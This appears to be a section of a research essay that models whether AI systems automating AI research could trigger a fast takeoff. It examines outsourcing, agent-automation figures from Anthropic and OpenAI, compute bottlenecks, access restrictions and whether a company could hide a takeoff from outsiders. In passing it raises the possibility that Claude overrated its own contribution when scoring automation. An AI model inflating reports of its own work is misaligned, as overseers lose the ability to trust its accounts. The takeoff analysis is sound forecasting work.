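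### Research effort that the estimates leave out

Outside research also affects the first of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth rates of researchers, experimental compute and the computing power that runs AI for research, weighted by spending on each. If companies also buy research from suppliers, and those purchases grow faster than the other inputs, leaving them out understates the growth of effort. The same progress then appears to come from less additional effort, which overstates the return to research.

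Suppose outside research makes up 20 percent of total effort while the rest triples every year. Nobody has published a growth rate for outside research, so these rates are only illustrations:

| Yearly growth of outside research | Yearly growth of total effort | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.12 | 13.8% |
| 3-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.00 | 15.4% |
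| 5-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.91 | 16.8% |
| 10-fold | 3.8-fold | 0.82 | 18.8% |

If outside research grows as fast as inside research, leaving it out does not bias the estimated return, even if it is a large part of the total. If it grows more slowly, leaving it out understates the return. Mercor's reported revenue growth of 70 percent would match the first row, but that figure is doubtful and covers only one supplier.

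These corrections don't change Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, since 9 percent is below every value in the last column, but they could change a closer result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures research effort by staff growth at frontier laboratories, which is 0.86 a year in logarithms, or about 2.4-fold. Efficiency grows by 0.92, so the return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, just above the 1 that self-sustaining acceleration requires in that model. If outside research is 20 percent of total effort, the return drops below 1 if outside research grows more than 3.2-fold a year, and to 0.91 if it grows fivefold.

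The return was uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Knowing exactly how fast research effort grows would remove 11 percent of the paper's uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45 percent. So better data on outside spending would help, but less than better data on efficiency.

Weighting by spending also gives no weight to free research, which is a drawback when studying outsourcing. It leaves out a published method that saves a company a year of work, but counts a contract at its full price even if it produces little. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using the number of human researchers in the whole field. That count includes academics who publish for free, but it gives every researcher equal weight, whether or not frontier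 companies use their work.

### Chips and money as part of the network

AI companies also rely on outsiders for most research on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields instead of organisations. Research and automation in one field make research in the others more productive. A podcast about the work, *Will AI transform economic growth?*, describes loops through software, hardware and general technology that strengthen one another. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

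The test, which resembles Burtsev's, is whether the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and make growth explosive. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a largest eigenvalue above 1. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields.

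This result describes what would follow if software research were fully automated, and is not evidence that such automation is near. It shows that an analysis limited to AI companies could miss feedback through their suppliers. For instance, if AI companies together have an internal entry of 0.8 and chip research has 0.1, the two pass the threshold when the product of the flows between them exceeds 0.18. But better chips take years to design, manufacture and install, so Ord's point about delay applies strongly. Feedback through chips could carry the field past the threshold without making takeoff abrupt.

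### Rivalry without sharing

A company may also speed up because of a rival that shares nothing with it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that each build only on their own research. Each decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all three lose everything. Takeoff in this model runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

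| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories compete to finish first | 50% | 18 months |
| Finishing first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximise their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months |

Gan assumes the 50 percent and sets the strength of the contest to reproduce it, so the first row can't be evidence of how hard real companies race. The other two shares are so low partly because the model ignores income from customers, which would give even a company without rivals a reason to improve its product. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes the laboratories choose 50 percent.

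The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Cutting the research share 150-fold makes takeoff only about three times as long, partly because quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace in this model. Total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with more chips. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of takeoff by only four months.

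In Burtsev's terms, the contest raises research effort but doesn't change the matrix. His scenario of global competition sets effort 20 percent above normal. In Gan's model, going from 0.33 to 50 percent makes research about 12 times as fast at a given level of capability and total computing power. The gap between 20 percent and 12-fold shows that the size of this effect is very uncertain.

More laboratories can also speed up research even if they exchange nothing. Gan finds that two laboratories would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50 percent, and four or five would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows. Each added laboratory brings its own computing power, so the result does not show what would happen if an existing company split in two.

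Sharing has opposite effects in the two models. Burtsev's open ecosystem has the shortest interval between AGI and superintelligence. In Gan's model, laboratories that published every finding at once would slow down to the pace of the joint rule, since none of them could get ahead and each would take the whole risk into account. Each result depends on an assumption about the effect that is central to the other model. Burtsev assumes that effort in the open ecosystem is 20 percent lower. Gan counts pooled research as the average of the laboratories' efforts, not the sum, so pooling can't make anyone more productive. In a model that included both effects, sharing could either speed up progress or slow it down.

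To separate them, an analyst can compare changes in pace with changes in effort. Suppose a company progresses 20 percent faster in the year after a rival releases a new model. If the company also increased its research effort by 44 percent, then with a λ of 0.5 the extra effort accounts for the whole speed-up, since 1.44^0.5 is 1.2. If effort rose by only 21 percent, it accounts for a speed-up of 10 percent, leaving about 9 percent that could come from what the company learned from its rival. With a λ of 0.75, only 4 percent is left, so an analyst who sets λ too low can easily mistake the effect of effort for a transfer of knowledge.

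## Adjusting the estimate when AI systems do the research

Training a human researcher takes years. Once a company has an AI system that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow and rent out further copies. Research effort can then grow quickly both inside and outside the company. An estimate based on human staff therefore needs to include how much AI multiplies research labour, with separate numbers for inside and outside the company.

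### Copying researchers and renting them

A company with its own AI researchers has less reason to buy research. It can assign another copy of the AI to a problem the same day and give it full access to the company's code and past results, without revealing its work to a supplier. But a supplier or university group that rents the same AI can take on projects that used to require a much larger team.

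Both arguments can be right at once. If outsiders supply a share q of all research effort, and AI multiplies their labour by m_out and the company's by m_in, their new share is

new share = q · m_out / (q · m_out + (1 − q) · m_in)

Suppose outsiders supply 20 percent of a company's research labour, and AI doubles the company's own labour. If AI raises outside labour by half, outsiders do more research than before, but their share falls to 16 percent. If AI triples outside labour, their share rises to 27 percent.

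The company has a price advantage because it pays only the cost of running its own model. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, values the median researcher's daily use of coding agents at $2,400 in customer prices. A university group of ten researchers who each used as much would pay about $6 million over 250 working days. A large data supplier could afford that, but few university groups could.

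The adjustment also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 72 percent of technical questions but only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents therefore seem least ready to replace outside suppliers in building environments, which are a large part of what AI companies buy. The low success rate also limits how much a supplier gains by renting agents for this work.

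### How far automation has gone

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much research their AI does, but they define them differently.

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% of research and development work in August 2026, under 1% in February |
| Anthropic: AI collaborates or leads | AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction | over 90% in August |
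| OpenAI: tasks of 2–4 hours | agents finish without human help | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| OpenAI: tasks of 4–8 hours | the same | 35% in October, 13% in March |

Anthropic rates automation on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area of the work. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The result would be too high if Claude overrated its own contribution.

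The index can also jump without a similar jump in productivity, because a task counts as AI-led only once it passes a cut-off. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go 35 percent faster.

OpenAI's best-known milestone is less precise than its task figures. In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents finished barely a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Both claims can be true because an intern may need help, but only the task figures measure how often. Even those figures may overstate the improvement because, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial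 ya completan casi la* (2026) notes, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

Outside researchers have found less automation than the headlines suggest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two NeurIPS projects (NeurIPS is a leading AI conference). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are too few for a success rate, and newer models might do better, but the study tested whether experts in the subject accept the finished research, which the company figures mostly leave out.

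In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. Research may therefore have sped up even if the evidence of full automation is weak.

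In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply. In OpenAI's data, the tasks that agents finish half the time are roughly two to four hours long or shorter. By contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours on METR's tests. The two figures cover different models and tasks, but real research does include more work that no automatic grader can check.

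### Turning automation into research effort

Agent use at OpenAI grew about 11-fold between May and October 2026, to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, but capability accelerated much less. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. Even if agents caused the whole difference, they would have raised the pace by 17 percent. Some of their effect could be yet to appear, because a model released in November draws on months of earlier research.

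A survey gives a better idea of the agents' value. OpenAI asked its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent. In a separate question about their team's computing power, the median answer was 30 percent.

The first answer suggests that 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply labour by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. If labour and compute each raise research effort by a constant percentage for every 1 percent increase, and doubling both doubles effort, the two answers together give compute 59 percent of the weight and labour 41 percent. Agents then increase research effort by

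1.67^0.41 = 1.23

With λ at 0.5, the pace rises by 11 percent. This calculation relies on hypothetical choices by people who like using the agents, but the effect is much smaller than the fourfold productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves. An analyst could use 1.67 as a first value for m_in and test the result with 1.2 and 4.

The agents' contribution to ideas is harder to count. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. If important improvements start with human ideas, agents mostly shorten the time between having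 an idea and knowing whether it works.

### When everyone rents the same researcher

Ten companies that rent the same AI have more research labour, but they may spend it finding the same things. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people can reach all of them slowly. If a share h of the apples is within the agents' reach, and no person does any picking, the share left on the tree is

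apples left = h · e^(−r·x) + (1 − h)

where x is spending on agents and r is how quickly they find apples.

Suppose agents can reach 40 of 100 improvements, and the first company spends enough to find 90 percent of those, or 36. A second company that starts from those results and spends the same amount on the same model finds 90 percent of the remaining four, or 3.6, a tenth as many. With a better model that can reach 60, it would instead find 90 percent of the remaining 24, or 21.6. On these assumptions, how much outside research adds depends much more on how soon outsiders get a better model than on how many of them rent the old one.

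Cunningham and Shetty give supporting examples. Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 percent. In the public training-speed contest that produced Muon, two patches from AI systems saved only about 1 percent each. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem, after which more runs of the same model added little.

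But people can create new easy improvements for agents to find. In the model, agents get further if people have already improved the starting point, and Cunningham and Shetty note that in reality each human discovery makes further agent discoveries possible. A university group with an original idea could therefore contribute far more with rented agents than ten groups that ask the same agents to improve the same code. The limits are also probably looser for improvements that agents can test with little time and compute, such as better prompts, than for pretraining, where a trial may take a long time and still not show what happens at full scale.

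### Labour without chips

Outsiders who rent AI researchers still need computing power to test ideas. A group with few chips can contribute a lot if a little more labour can make up for fewer experiments. But if labour and experiments have to grow together, the group's rented researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, here ε (epsilon). It is the percentage change in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. In the formula that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use, research effort is

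F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1) / ε

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When ε is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute. When ε is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however much labour is added.

The value of ε also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration without new chips. If ε is above 1, λ still has to exceed β. If ε is exactly 1, λ · (1 − γ) has to exceed β, which is harder to satisfy. If ε is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

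To see what this means for outsourcing, imagine a company with 100 units of labour and 100 of research compute, and outside groups with 100 units of labour but only one of compute. With γ at 0.5, the outsiders' research effort compared with the company's would be

| Elasticity ε | Today | After everyone's labour grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
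| 2.58 | 35% | 72% |

In the first two rows, progress concentrates where the chips are, and distributing more AI researchers barely changes that. In the last row, cheap AI labour removes much of the company's advantage in chips.

Whitfill and Wu estimated ε from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per researcher. Their first calculation gives an ε of 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute would go with a sixfold rise in compute per researcher.

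Their second calculation replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models:

experiments = x · research compute / training compute

The factor x is 1 if a trial has to be full-sized and 1,000 if a trial a thousandth as large is just as informative. Computation got cheaper, but models grew so fast that each full-sized trial became more expensive, even relative to wages. This calculation gives an ε of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments would be perfect complements.

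The data cannot show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first calculation is sensitive to how the price of compute is measured. When they changed the measure, ε fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. But when ε is only slightly below 1, the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters at first. With ε at 0.89, ten times the labour produces 2.9 times the effort, compared with 3.2 times when ε is exactly 1.

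AI researchers have described the same constraint from experience. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for compute. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If every doubling of labour alone has the same proportional effect, each one would speed up progress by 7 to 36 percent.

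These are guesses from March 2024 by people the interviewers knew professionally, who probably expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. The interviews are more useful for showing where people without many chips could help. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task, was limited more by talent than by compute. Improving prompts and the software around a model also takes few chips. Outsiders could design experiments that reveal more per run, or find ways to predict large-scale results from small trials, which would raise x for everyone. But some methods don't work in small trials. Training on human ratings, for instance, may not help GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-4.

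Someone inside the company also has to decide who gets the chips. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects this to remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which is harder to automate than coding. It considers a company whose algorithmic efficiency now rises fourfold a year, and suggests that AI researchers might raise that to 4.8-fold, eightfold or even 40-fold, though it calls the last unlikely. Measured in doublings per year, progress would be 13, 50 or 166 percent faster.

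### Who gets to use the best model

An AI company can also decide that outsiders may not rent its best researcher.

| Restriction | Effect on delay | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The best model stays inside the company | outsiders wait for a release or for a rival's equivalent | nobody outside can do research with it or train on its answers |
| Only approved customers get it | short for them, long for everyone else | gains concentrate among partners |
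| The company cuts off one customer | the time that customer needs to switch | small if another model is nearly as good |

According to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, in April 2026 Anthropic published results for Mythos, its best model, but did not plan to release it publicly. It gave access only to a limited group of partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Other companies could learn that such performance was possible, but they couldn't use the model.

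In August 2026, after SpaceX bought the coding-software company Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, so Cursor now belongs to a competitor. How much losing access would harm Cursor's own research depends on the next-best model it can rent. If that model is two months behind OpenAI's, Cursor would lose roughly two months of AI progress plus the time it takes to adapt its software. If all the leading companies refused to supply it, Cursor would need its new owner's models or an open-weight one.

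Restrictions on access to new models matter more as research speeds up. If the efficiency of AI researchers triples yearly, it doubles every 7.6 months, and a developer that holds back a model for four months gives insiders a 1.4-fold advantage over people using the previous one. If efficiency doubles every two months, the same wait gives insiders a fourfold advantage. A long wait also leaves suppliers with only older AI to improve what they sell back, which weakens the return flow that a network needs to pass the threshold for accelerating together.

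The lag between open and closed models needs a correction for the same reason. Analysts usually measure it from the closed model's release, so they miss the time its developer had already been using it. Adding four months of internal use to a measured lag of four months raises the leader's ratio to its rivals from 1.4 to 2.1, which is enough to require modelling the organisations separately. If efficiency also doubled in half the time, the ratio would be 4.3 and the leader would be best modelled alone.

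But a developer that keeps a model for internal use loses revenue, learns less about where the model fails in other people's work, and may lose staff and customers to a rival that releases more.

### Could one company hide a fast takeoff?

If one company can keep its best model to itself, it might go through much of a takeoff before outsiders notice. According to Hyperdimensional, the automation of AI research will probably happen almost entirely out of public view, and most people might overlook even a dramatic acceleration because AI already improves faster than they can follow.

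Secrecy would be easier than it was for large projects in the past. A small group of people could direct thousands of AI researchers, and the company could read all the AI systems' messages and erase their memories. It could pay its bills by selling older models. From outside, a data centre running AI researchers looks like one that serves customers. The company would also have reasons for secrecy, because news of an acceleration could push rivals to speed up or a government to step in.

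Other facts make a completely hidden takeoff less likely. Companies still depend on human staff, who may talk, and they have to buy chips and electricity in quantities that suppliers notice. Investors want to know what they are paying for. Companies have also recently disclosed more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its models predict text they haven't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the measurements include an unreleased model with a clear lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist conceding that publishing them gives competitors a better idea of the company's position.

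These disclosures make it harder to believe that either company is hiding a takeoff now. They would be less reassuring later, because a company can stop publishing, and a takeoff that lasted three months could begin and end between two reports. The measurements can also mislead. OpenAI admits that it tested its models on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the trend could be an artefact. Evaluators who work inside the company every day would be more likely to notice an acceleration than readers of an occasional report, though the company would have to let them report it.

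### Researchers who cannot resign

Trammell notes that AI researchers, unlike human staff, would presumably not be tempted to leave and found competitors, and that some models of economic growth imply this would greatly help technological development.

This is probably because a company invests more in research when it expects to keep the results. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn $160 million if the team stays, but only $40 million if the team leaves to found a competitor. If there is a 60 percent chance that the team leaves, the expected income is $88 million and the company won't pay for the project. If AI researchers who can't leave do the work instead, the expected income is $160 million and the company will pay for it. The company can also share all its results with every AI researcher, whereas it might keep human teams apart to protect secrets. That would reduce duplicated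 work and so raise λ inside the company.

Using AI systems as researchers could speed up or slow down progress across the field as a whole. Employees who leave to found companies spread know-how and new approaches. If AI researchers replace those people, the leader does more research but a smaller share of it reaches other organisations. Suppose the stock of ideas doubles yearly and ideas take three months to reach rivals. If the share of the leader's ideas that stays private then rises from 10 to 30 percent, the ratio of the leader's stock to a rival's rises from 1.3 to 1.7. This larger lead makes a local takeoff more likely, even if total research increases.

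Theft could undo the advantage. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the whole AI workforce and needs only the chips to run it, whereas a departing employee takes only what they remember. Renting a model to a competitor doesn't create a similar leak, because the rented copy has the model's general skills but not the developer's private files. For now, people supervise the work that Claude leads and have supplied nearly all the core ideas that OpenAI's researchers named, so employees who can resign hold much of the knowledge worth taking.
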